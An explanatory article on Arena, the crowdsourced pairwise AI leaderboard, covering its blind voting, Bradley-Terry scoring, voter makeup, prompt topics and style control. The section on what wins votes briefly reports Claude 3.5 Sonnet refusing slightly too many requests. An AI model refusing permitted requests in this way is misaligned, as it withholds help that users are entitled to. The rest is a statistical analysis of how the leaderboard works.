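# Crowdsourced pairwise leaderboards and whose preferences they carry into AI models

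## How do blind votes become a ranking of AI models?

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models using people's votes between two answers to the same prompt. The largest is Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. The company behind the site uses these votes to compute a score for each model and publishes a ranking by score. Developers cite their rank when they launch a model, and Arena shares some of the votes with them to help improve the next one. The voters are volunteers, and far more people use the resulting models than vote, so it matters what the scores measure.

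### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle, and the voter starts one by typing a request into an empty text box. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' description of the platform, explains that they preset no prompts because they wanted varied requests that resemble real use. A voter might ask for a cover letter, a code fix or a poem. The site sends the request to two models and shows the answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. In the founders' design, the voter then has four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie", and "both are bad". Someone who can't decide yet may keep chatting with both models and vote later.

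The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it while the names were hidden, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat.

A voter can get around the hidden names by asking a chatbot who made it, so the founders at first screened out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a language model has flagged prompts that try to uncover a model's identity, and Arena discards those votes (less than 4% of the total). Arena also removes some of the votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, about another 10%, and since September 2025 it has dropped votes from people whose voting pattern looks statistically arbitrary.

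In the site's other modes, people can choose a model by name and talk to it directly. Votes between named models have never counted toward the ranking. But in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena had to estimate and remove two biases in these votes, which favored the answer on the left and any model from the same developer as the one the person had just been talking to.

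### Why the founders wanted votes

Most tests of language models in 2023 were fixed sets of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues criticized these tests for three reasons. The questions are not open-ended, so they miss much of what people do with a chatbot. They also stay the same, so they can leak into the text that developers train on, and a model may then do well from memory. Finally, for many tasks nobody can write down a correct answer.

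Live prompts deal with the second problem quite well. The platform, then called LMArena, reported in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were new. Voters compare two answers rather than mark each out of ten because strangers who share no grading standard can still say which answer they like better.

A vote records which answer somebody preferred, and that may not be the correct one. To check how much this matters, the founders took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, and one of two weaker models. They had Berkeley graduate students judge these again, blind, with a search engine and three to five minutes for each. Voters agreed with the individual students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% of cases against one opponent and 90% against the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made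 mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller share of wins than either student did, against both weaker models. The votes are therefore an informative but somewhat noisy measure of quality. However, the check was small and its judges were graduate students at one university, so it cannot establish whether a wider public would have voted the same way.

The platform has changed its name twice. Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as a side project of LMSYS, a Berkeley-led research group, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. In September 2024 it moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give it more independence. In April 2025 the founders turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform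 LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. The company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026, announcing the change on the 28th according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be a poor way to rank the models, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for exactly this kind of paired comparison. Each model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score, here written ξ, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that one model beats the other:

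$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of winning a vote between them. As the gap grows, the higher-scoring model's chance rises towards 100% without reaching it. Adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The scores are the set of numbers that best accounts for all the votes at once. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for the result of each battle, and the penalty for that battle is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if the trial scores gave the eventual winner a 90% chance, and 2.3 if they gave it a 10% chance. The computer adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. A win over a highly ranked model therefore raises a score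 more than a win over a low-ranked one, and two models that have never been paired can be compared through the opponents they share.

The platform first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which move a player's rating up or down after each game. Elo suits players who improve or decline, but its results depend on the order of the games, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the ratings swung considerably. The team first tried averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, then moved to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order. Press reports still call the scores Elo.

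A single number per model cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or show that one model is better at code while another is better at poetry. Chiang and colleagues point out that their margins of error remain valid when the formula is not strictly true. In that case, however, the margins apply to the best single-number summary of the votes, which can still leave out things a user would care about.

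The scoring also needs a rule for ties. *Human level representation*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes early scoring code that gave each model half a win for either "tie" or "both are bad". A tie between two excellent answers therefore counted the same as one between two useless answers. The ranking only compares models with each other, so a model can be at the top even if voters find many of its answers inadequate.

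### Reading the October 2026 table

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reproduced Arena's main text ranking for the week of 12 to 18 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 ± 9 points from 4,892 votes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1507 ± 8 points from 6,272 votes.

Numbers of this size are not raw values of ξ. They look like the chess scale, which would fit the platform's start with Elo ratings, and on that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula then becomes

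$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where R is the published score. For a gap of 18 points, the power of ten comes to about 0.902, and 1 divided by 1.902 is 0.526. The leader should win about 52.6% of decisive votes against the runner-up. In a hundred such battles that is 52 or 53 wins against 47 or 48, a difference no individual user would notice. (If ties still enter as half-wins, 52.6% is the leader's share of points, ties included. With three ties in every ten battles, its share of the decisive votes would be nearer 53.7%.)

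Even when the gap between two scores is large, the lower-scored model should still win some votes. On Arena's leaderboard in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 1506 and IBM's small open-weight model Granite 4.1 8B had 1306. A 200-point gap predicts a 76% win rate for the higher-scored model, so voters should prefer Granite's answer about one time in four. Arena listed Granite at $0.09 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and Claude Fable 5 at $40.

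The figures after the plus-or-minus sign are confidence intervals, which the example LMArena released with its ranking code computes at the 95% level. If the site repeatedly collected the same number of votes from the same sort of voters asking the same sort of questions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would produce. The interval therefore accounts for random variation in the votes collected. If the voters as a group differ from the people who will use the model, more votes narrow the interval around the same skewed score.

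In the October table, the interval for the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, ran from 1516 to 1534, and the interval for the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, ran from 1499 to 1515, ending one point below the leader's. Arena uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. On the published figures, Gemini could only be first, while Claude could be anywhere from second to at least ninth, because seven models listed below it had intervals that reached past 1499. If the two margins of error are treated as independent, which is roughly right, Gemini's 18-point lead is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The lead was therefore probably real but tiny, with Gemini predicted to win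 between 51% and 54% of votes against Claude.

Gemini 4 Argon had slipped to second place in the standings for 23 to 29 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It scored 1520, plus or minus 5, behind a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 1527, plus or minus 10. Those intervals overlap, so the two were tied under Arena's rule. Argon had by then gathered almost six times as many votes as in October, and its margin of error had shrunk from 9 points to 5.

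### Which models meet

The platform chooses which models to pair, and votes are too scarce to use on matchups with a predictable winner. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pair for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In simulations based on 213,576 past votes, estimating the win rates between pairs to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing. For the Bradley-Terry scores, which are what most readers look at, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

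Later rules for choosing which models appear in battles gave more weight to what visitors want to see. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a public model was more likely to appear the higher its score and the greater its uncertainty. The version of 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes the odds as typically equal for all public models, with extra appearances for new and leading ones. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must pit two public models against each other, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model under a code name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the table. If it collected them before its public release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

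Uneven pairing would distort the scores if the fit counted every vote equally. Arena corrects for this by giving votes on more common pairs less weight. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a tenth as much. Arena concludes in its policy that the scores "remain unbiased" whatever odds the site sets for each pair. That is a fair claim about the effect of pairing, but when Arena strengthened the correction in July 2025, the margins of error grew and more models tied.

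### What the score averages over

Arena's published formula weights votes by pair of models, but not by voter, language or topic. A polling firm that reaches too few older people will normally count each of them for more, so that the sample matches the census. Arena's scores are averages over whoever came to the site and whatever they typed. People may vote as often as they like, so frequent visitors count for more than occasional ones. Arena does publish separate tables for subjects such as coding, and it adjusts its main text ranking for the length and formatting of answers, but neither step makes the voters resemble any particular population.

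The mix of prompts can change which model ranks first, even when the models stay the same and everyone votes carefully and in good faith. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B on programming questions and 45% on everything else. If half of all prompts concern programming, A wins 52.5% overall, almost exactly the October leader's margin. If only a fifth do, A wins 48% and drops to second.

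The mix of prompts shifted in May 2026, when Arena began counting battles drawn from direct chats, which it noted leaned towards coding and longer, harder requests. The founders expected a skew among users too, with most being "LLM hobbyists and researchers". They listed this as a limitation of their method, along with the doubt whether prompts typed into a chat website resemble professional use. LMArena was less cautious in 2025, when it described the leaderboard as "collective, real-world judgment".

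Votes of this kind can also shape the models themselves. A developer collects many of people's choices between pairs of answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, often with the same Bradley-Terry formula. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes it as a standard technique for aligning models with what users expect.

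## Who votes, and how much can a few voters change?

Anyone can vote on Arena, and its published voting records contain no names, ages or occupations. Outsiders know about the voters only from a few statements by the founders and the company, and from counting how often the same network address appears in the records.

### Age, sex, country and occupation

LMSYS guessed, without surveying voters, that most would be hobbyists and researchers "eager to experiment" with the newest models. Still, the founders ran the site, and a free page for comparing unnamed chatbots would plausibly attract such people.

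The company's later descriptions of its users are broader but no more precise. In its FAQ, LMArena describes a community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving the size of any group. When it announced $150 million in new funding in January, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and referred to evidence from "a diverse panel of real users". The announcement doesn't break these users down by country, age, sex or occupation. In survey research, a panel is usually a group that researchers recruited to match some population. Arena's users chose to take part on their own, and most of them could come from just a few of the 150 countries.

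The language of the prompts gives some idea of where voters live, though many people write to chatbots in English whatever their first language. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.26 million votes from a later release of the voting log, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Its counts work out at 57% English, 11% Chinese and 9% Russian, with Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese and French each under 1.6%. The two samples differ in more than their dates, so the English share may have fallen less than it appears.

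About a quarter of Arena's users work in software development, according to Summify's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an automated summary of a podcast interview with the company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. This is the only figure for occupation, and its source is shaky, since the summary also misstates the January funding round as $100 million. The summary mentions user surveys and the risk of response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. If the figure is roughly right, software developers are many times more common on Arena than in any country's workforce, but most users do something else.

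There is no such evidence for the age or sex of Arena's voters. Figures such as "80% male" circulate without a source. Dataconomy reports early estimates that about 80% of ChatGPT's users were male just after its launch, and adds that women later came to outnumber men. Nothing connects either finding to the people who vote on Arena.

### A small share of voters casts many of the votes

Researchers can use the public log to count repeat voters. Chen and colleagues found 1,795,852 battles and 491,867 voter identifiers between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024, an average of fewer than four votes per identifier. Each identifier is a code that the platform computed from the voter's network address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so researchers can tell that two votes came from the same address without seeing the address.

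The number of votes per identifier varied widely. About 70% of the battles were between two models that stayed unchanged throughout the period. In those battles, the most active 1% of identifiers, roughly 4,000, cast 22% of the votes, or around 70 each. The 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month were 6% of the total and cast 29% of the votes, about 15 each. The rest averaged between two and three.

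These shares describe network addresses, which are a poor substitute for people. A university or an office may send everyone's traffic through one address, so that many people appear in the log as one very active voter. This makes voting look more concentrated than it was. One person may also vote from a phone, a work computer and a home connection whose address changes every few weeks, and so appear as several occasional voters, which makes voting look less concentrated. The log doesn't show which effect is larger.

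A platform with user accounts can count people more reliably. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where voters must log in through Hugging Face to compare 3D objects that AI models have generated from a picture. By the end of May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes there. The median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2, while 3.7% of users cast more than 50. Ebert concludes that participation was broad and did not depend on a few "super voters". That seems a little generous, because the mean is almost twice the median and the roughly 300 people with more than 50 votes must have cast at least 12% of the total.

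Heavy voters can skew a ranking only if their preferences differ from other people's. The Arena log is not enough to establish whether they do in general, but it shows one way voters changed as they gained experience.

### Voters became harder to please

Chen and colleagues tested whether people judge AI more harshly as it improves. They used models on Arena that had stayed the same: dated versions that developers promise not to alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and open-weight models, whose published parameters do not change. They compared each of 2,231 pairs of these models only with itself at different dates, so a shift towards weaker models on the site could not produce the result.

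For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between the two periods for all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The models on the site got much better between May 2023 and August 2024. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, up slightly from 19.4% in May 2023.

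The crowd might have changed, with forgiving enthusiasts arriving first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared the same voters over time. Among identifiers seen over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Where the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a wide margin of error. Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones, with "both are bad" rising by 1.25 points on first recorded votes for each later month of arrival. They had probably come to expect more after using better chatbots elsewhere, but the log does not record what else they used.

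A shift to harder requests could produce the same pattern, but adjusting for each prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length only lowered the rise to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English requests it was still 1.30. This evidence is good but incomplete, because the log contains no text and the recorded features of the prompts explain only about 2% of the variation in these votes. People may have been asking for more in ways the labels miss. The data also cannot distinguish voters whose standards have risen from voters who read more carefully and notice more mistakes. Changes to the website are a less likely cause, because the share kept rising in the periods between them.

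When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the higher-rated model's answer 66.5% of the time, with no trend between January and August. That share had fallen in the first months of 2023, when there were few votes. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for either model, while the share of ties stayed flat.

Harsher voting can still change the scores. Under the platform's early scoring rule, a "both are bad" vote gave each model half a win. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.5% of the votes that name a winner. If 70% of all votes name a winner, the stronger model gets 61.6% of the points, which gives it a lead of 82 on Arena's scale. If only 56% do, it gets 59.2% and leads by 65. The order stays the same, but the lead shrinks by a fifth without any change in either model.

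This matters for anyone who would treat Arena's regulars as a panel of experienced users. Within the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to vote "both are bad" than people with fewer. Regulars are therefore slightly harsher judges of whether an answer is good enough, and their verdicts from different years are not comparable. Their choices between two models look steadier, but the 66.5% is an average over many pairs, so opposite shifts could cancel out. It also measures whether voters kept agreeing with a ranking that Arena's own voters had produced. People who have never visited the site might rank the models differently, however consistent the regulars are.

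### Millions of visitors, thousands of votes per model

Arena has grown a great deal since that log ended. In early August 2024 the site recorded about 5,800 battles a day. LMArena claimed more than 60 million conversations a month in its January 2026 funding announcement, and by June it claimed 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in appearing large because it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

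Any one score rests on far fewer votes. The top two in the October 2026 text ranking rested on roughly 5,000 and 6,000.

Part of the gap arises because many visitors never vote. In 2024, LMSYS reported over a million visitors but only about 90,000 voters, and explained that people could also use the site to chat directly with a model. Arena also compares models on other tasks, such as generating images and video, and votes on those presumably count towards the company's total but not towards the text ranking. Votes cast after the models' names are visible do not count either, and the filters remove more. The remaining votes are spread over a long list of models, and each new model starts with none. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

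Voters therefore select themselves twice, first by coming to the site and then by choosing to vote. According to the 2024 figures, only about one visitor in eleven voted. Since March 2026, Arena has inserted battles into ordinary chats, which may have added votes from some people who only came to use a chatbot.

### How few votes can decide first place

When two models are almost level, very few votes can decide which one comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 votes that the platform had released for a tiny set whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would have taken far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes with the largest effect and recomputed all the scores.

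On the full data, OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and its GPT-4-1106-preview second, but removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A loss like that lowers a strong model's score more than a loss to an equal would. Removing three votes changed which models made the top five.

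Huang and colleagues ran the same check on rankings of other kinds, including a sports league:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
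| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the basketball data, removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team, even though nobody votes on who wins a game. This kind of sensitivity mostly reflects how close the leaders are, so it isn't good evidence about whether individual results are reliable. MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged its answers and its 80 questions were written to separate strong models from weak ones. But MT-bench also covers only six models, and a wider gap between the best two would also make the ranking harder to change.

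The two votes were also chosen with hindsight. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the text votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Ranks that allow for margins of error were also more stable. Changing which models shared first place required removing 29 well-chosen votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

The October 2026 leader, Gemini 4 Argon, had a larger lead of 18 points, which put its expected win rate about 2.6 percentage points above 50%. With 4,892 votes, removing one of its wins lowers its win rate by roughly 0.01 percentage points, so reversing the order would take about 250 well-chosen removals. This rough estimate ignores Arena's weighting of pairs and its adjustment for style, but it suggests that one enthusiastic voter could settle a near-tie, while overturning even a modest lead would take a large group of people who share a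 preference.

### Defences against manipulation

Such a group could also form on purpose, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can deliberately manipulate the votes. In 2024 the founders built a first defence, which compared each voter's choices with earlier voters' choices between the same models and flagged people whose choices differed by more than chance would explain.

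LMSYS tested a check for abnormal users on 25 people whose inputs were plainly repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the check flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, mostly because they behaved normally some of the time.

Arena has since added filters for suspect prompts and arbitrary voting. Other researchers have proposed requiring voters to log in and limiting how often each can vote. 3D Arena's login ties every vote to an account. A statistical check there flagged 31 of the 8,096 users, though Ebert could not independently confirm that the rest were genuine.

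A strict filter that compares voters with the majority could discard honest votes along with fraudulent ones, because an honest person with unusual needs may also disagree with the crowd more than chance would explain. The founders' test cannot show how often this happens, because they picked its ordinary users partly for showing no abnormal behaviour.

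## What do voters ask the models?

Arena's voters write the prompts as well as judge the answers, so they also decide what the ranking tests. In the platform's first year, one voter asked for things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, another for a version of the word game Hangman that draws a snowman, and a third which of two films came out first. LMSYS published these prompts to show that some requests separate strong models from weak ones better than others. For the snowman game, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a working program, while Meta's Llama 2 only described one. For the film question, both models gave the same correct dates.

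### Languages and length

English made up 77% of conversations in the founders' data of January 2024, but its share has since fallen. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used the language labels on about 1.8 million battles and found that other languages rose from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese peaked at 16.4% in March 2024, around the time the platform introduced a separate Chinese ranking, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

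Several of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. Their figures after August 2024 come only from battles involving Cohere's models. Voters can't choose which models they get, so this shouldn't distort the mix of languages much, but the later sample is far smaller.

In the January 2024 data, the average prompt was 95 tokens long, or about 70 English words. The typical prompt was probably shorter, because a few long pasted texts can raise the average. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its answers. At most about 30% of voters could therefore have asked a follow-up question, so the votes provide little evidence about how models handle long conversations. They provide no evidence about very long documents, because the site's code limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly four pages.

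### Topics

To find out what people asked about, LMSYS used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A program compressed each list to five numbers and grouped prompts whose lists were close together, with at least 32 prompts in each group. GPT-4-Turbo then read ten prompts from each group and wrote a label for it.

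The result was 600 groups, the largest holding about 1% of the prompts. LMSYS also compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several groups, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in place of voters:

| Topic group | Share of prompts | GPT-4's win rate against Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry writing | 1.1% | 66.7% |
| Linguistic analysis and wordplay | 0.7% | 58.3% |
| Travel itineraries | 0.4% | 58.3% |
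| C and C++ multi-threading | 0.3% | 86.7% |
| Python game programming | 0.2% | 96.7% |
| SQL database queries | 0.2% | 73.3% |
| Python basics | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Film recommendations | 0.2% | 53.3% |

Four of the eight groups in the table are about programming. LMSYS took the small size of the groups as a sign of diversity, but small groups can add up to one large subject.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, categorized the prompts in a later Arena release of 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow groups, then combined these into 53 topics and eight broad categories, using a language model's suggestions and correcting them by hand. Programming and related subjects made up about 30% of all prompts. The rest covered science and education, business, creative work, everyday life and specialist subjects such as history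 and medicine. By Arena's own labels, about 6% of prompts involved mathematics.

The prompts are varied, as LMSYS concluded, but nearly a third of them come from software development. This fits the rough estimate that a quarter of Arena's users work in that field. Software's share of the prompts has probably not fallen since 2025, because the battles that Arena began drawing from direct chats in 2026 lean towards coding.

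### How this compares with everyday use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, provides the best available evidence on ordinary use. Automated classifiers sorted a random sample of 1.58 million messages by topic, and the researchers never saw the text. The study covers consumer use of ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users at the time.

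Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, gives the shares as 28.3% for practical guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. These are probably averages over the whole sample, since United Nations University reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% during the study. Harvard's D3, a research institute, reported in its summary that computer programming made up just 4.2% of messages as of June 2025.

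Programming was therefore about seven times as common on Arena as on ChatGPT in roughly the same months. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Jung and colleagues' 30% includes data analysis, server administration and questions about AI models, not all of which the ChatGPT study would count as programming. Even so, programming and all other topics outside ChatGPT's three largest together made up only about 22% of messages, so matching the definitions could narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

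Writing, advice and information seeking are much harder to compare because the ChatGPT study classifies messages mostly by what the person wants done, while Jung and colleagues classify prompts by subject. A pupil's request for help with algebra counts as practical guidance in the first scheme (tutoring alone is about 10% of ChatGPT messages) and as mathematics in the second. A request to polish a sales email counts as writing in the first and could fall under marketing in the second. These figures therefore can't show whether Arena's voters ask for less advice than other people do.

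ChatGPT is also an imperfect stand-in for all everyday use. Its consumer messages don't include people who write code with dedicated AI tools or another company's chatbot. Non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% during the study, and some work-related requests may have gone to those tools. A developer choosing a model for programmers might find Arena's mix of requests closer to its customers' needs than ChatGPT's.

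Not every pairwise leaderboard attracts this many programmers. The French government runs one called compar:IA, which has spread partly through schools and universities. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that 89% of its prompts were in French by February 2026. Science and technology, a category broad enough to include programming, accounted for 17.7% of topic labels, education for 14.3%, and politics and government for 6.4%. These aren't shares of prompts, because a prompt can evidently have more than one label. The site works much like Arena but has a different mix of topics, which suggests that the mix depends heavily on how a site finds its users.

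Both sites may get too few requests from people's jobs. Termignon and colleagues think compar:IA's users often withhold confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish whatever they type. Arena's founders also required users to agree to the public release of their data, so its voters had the same reason to withhold a client's contract or a patient's notes.

### Testing a model and using one

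People who test a chatbot often already know the answer to their question, unlike most people who ask it for help. They may pick a question because earlier models got it wrong. "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became popular because models that process word fragments tend to miscount letters. Jung and colleagues found it 205 times in the 2025 release, with only small changes in wording.

Test questions help because a voter who already knows the answer can catch a mistake. When the founders checked the votes, overlooked mistakes were one of the main weaknesses they found. But a popular riddle stops being useful once all the leading models solve it, and skill at riddles may not carry over to drafting a letter or planning a trip.

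More than 1,000 prompts in the same release were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole release, even though the answers often barely differed. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. Some voters may have liked one greeting better, but that is weak evidence of which model is more capable. Greetings made up only about 1% of the votes, so they can't have moved the scores much.

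Repeated prompts are more common. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. They counted exact copies and near-copies, whose numerical representations were almost the same. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% with near-copies included.

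Duplicates can come from one person repeating a prompt, as well as from many people sharing a test question. The site draws new models after each vote, so anyone who wants to compare several models has good reason to paste in the same request again. Some people also send junk, and LMSYS described users who might type "hi" a hundred times. Cohere's testing of extra model variants in early 2025 may also have contributed to the March peak, because a battle between two Cohere models would put the same prompt in Cohere's records twice, unless the researchers removed such pairs.

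The 20% figure also describes the requests reaching the models, and the ranking now discards some of the votes on the most repeated prompts. The repetition matters most because it weakens the founders' argument that live prompts are hard to prepare for. A developer that knows last month's questions knows a modest part of next month's and a larger part of their general style.

It is harder to tell how many of the remaining prompts are tests. Termignon and colleagues warn that people on sites like theirs may take on an "evaluative or experimental mindset" and send shorter, simpler prompts than they would in daily life, but they list this as a possible limitation and do not measure it. Arena's average of 95 tokens per prompt is not enough to tell, because a mix of one-line riddles and long pasted programs could produce it.

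### How the mix can reverse the order

The query mix matters only if models have different strengths. Jung and colleagues checked this by correlating the ranking within each topic with the overall ranking, where 1 means the two are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering and server administration, so more questions about home repairs would barely change the overall order. It was 0.70 for building the visible part of web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

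Some of this variation is chance, since small topics have few votes per model. Chance can't explain the most extreme case, MiniMax-M1, which ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Even with a high correlation across all 53 models, rankings can change in ways that matter to developers, because the top few models are often separated by very little.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its programming battles against model B and 47% of all their other battles. If programming makes up 30% of the prompts, as on Arena in 2025, A's overall win rate is

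$$0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.47 = 0.509$$

which puts A about 6 points ahead on Arena's scale. If programming makes up 4.2%, as on ChatGPT, the win rate becomes

$$0.042 \times 0.60 + 0.958 \times 0.47 = 0.475$$

and A is about 17 points behind. A leads whenever programming exceeds about 23% of prompts. The two programming shares rest on different definitions, so this illustrates the size of the effect and doesn't correct any real ranking.

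Arena could make such a correction by giving programming votes less weight. In this example, the margin of error on A's win rate would grow by only about 15%, because most of the votes are on other subjects. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose topics and weights, and tried it with ten practitioners. One of them ignored a model's 100% win rate in a mathematics category because that rate was based on too few votes.

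Changes in the mix of questions over time also distort the scores of models that have left the site. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with most battles on the first task in the first half and on the second task in the second half. One model, D, lost to model B 90% of the time on the first task but beat it 80% of the time on the second. When D retired at the halfway point, it missed most of the battles on the second task, and the four models finished in a different order than when all of them stayed. The simulated tasks differed much more than most of Arena's topics appear to, so the real distortion is probably smaller. It would be largest for a retired model that was unusually good at a kind of question that has since become more common, such as coding questions or questions in Russian.

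## What kinds of answers win votes?

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users had found better in practice. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an Interconnects newsletter post based on a reading of battles between the two models, attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. The ranking would partly measure layout if voters were rewarding the lists, so the platform's team looked for a way to remove layout's effect from the scores.

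### How style control works

LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens and how many headers, lists and bold passages it contained. It then added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

z₁ is the difference in length, and z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in headers, lists and bold text. Each γ measures how strongly its difference is associated with winning. If every γ is zero, this is the ordinary formula.

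The differences are relative. For length, the calculation starts from

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

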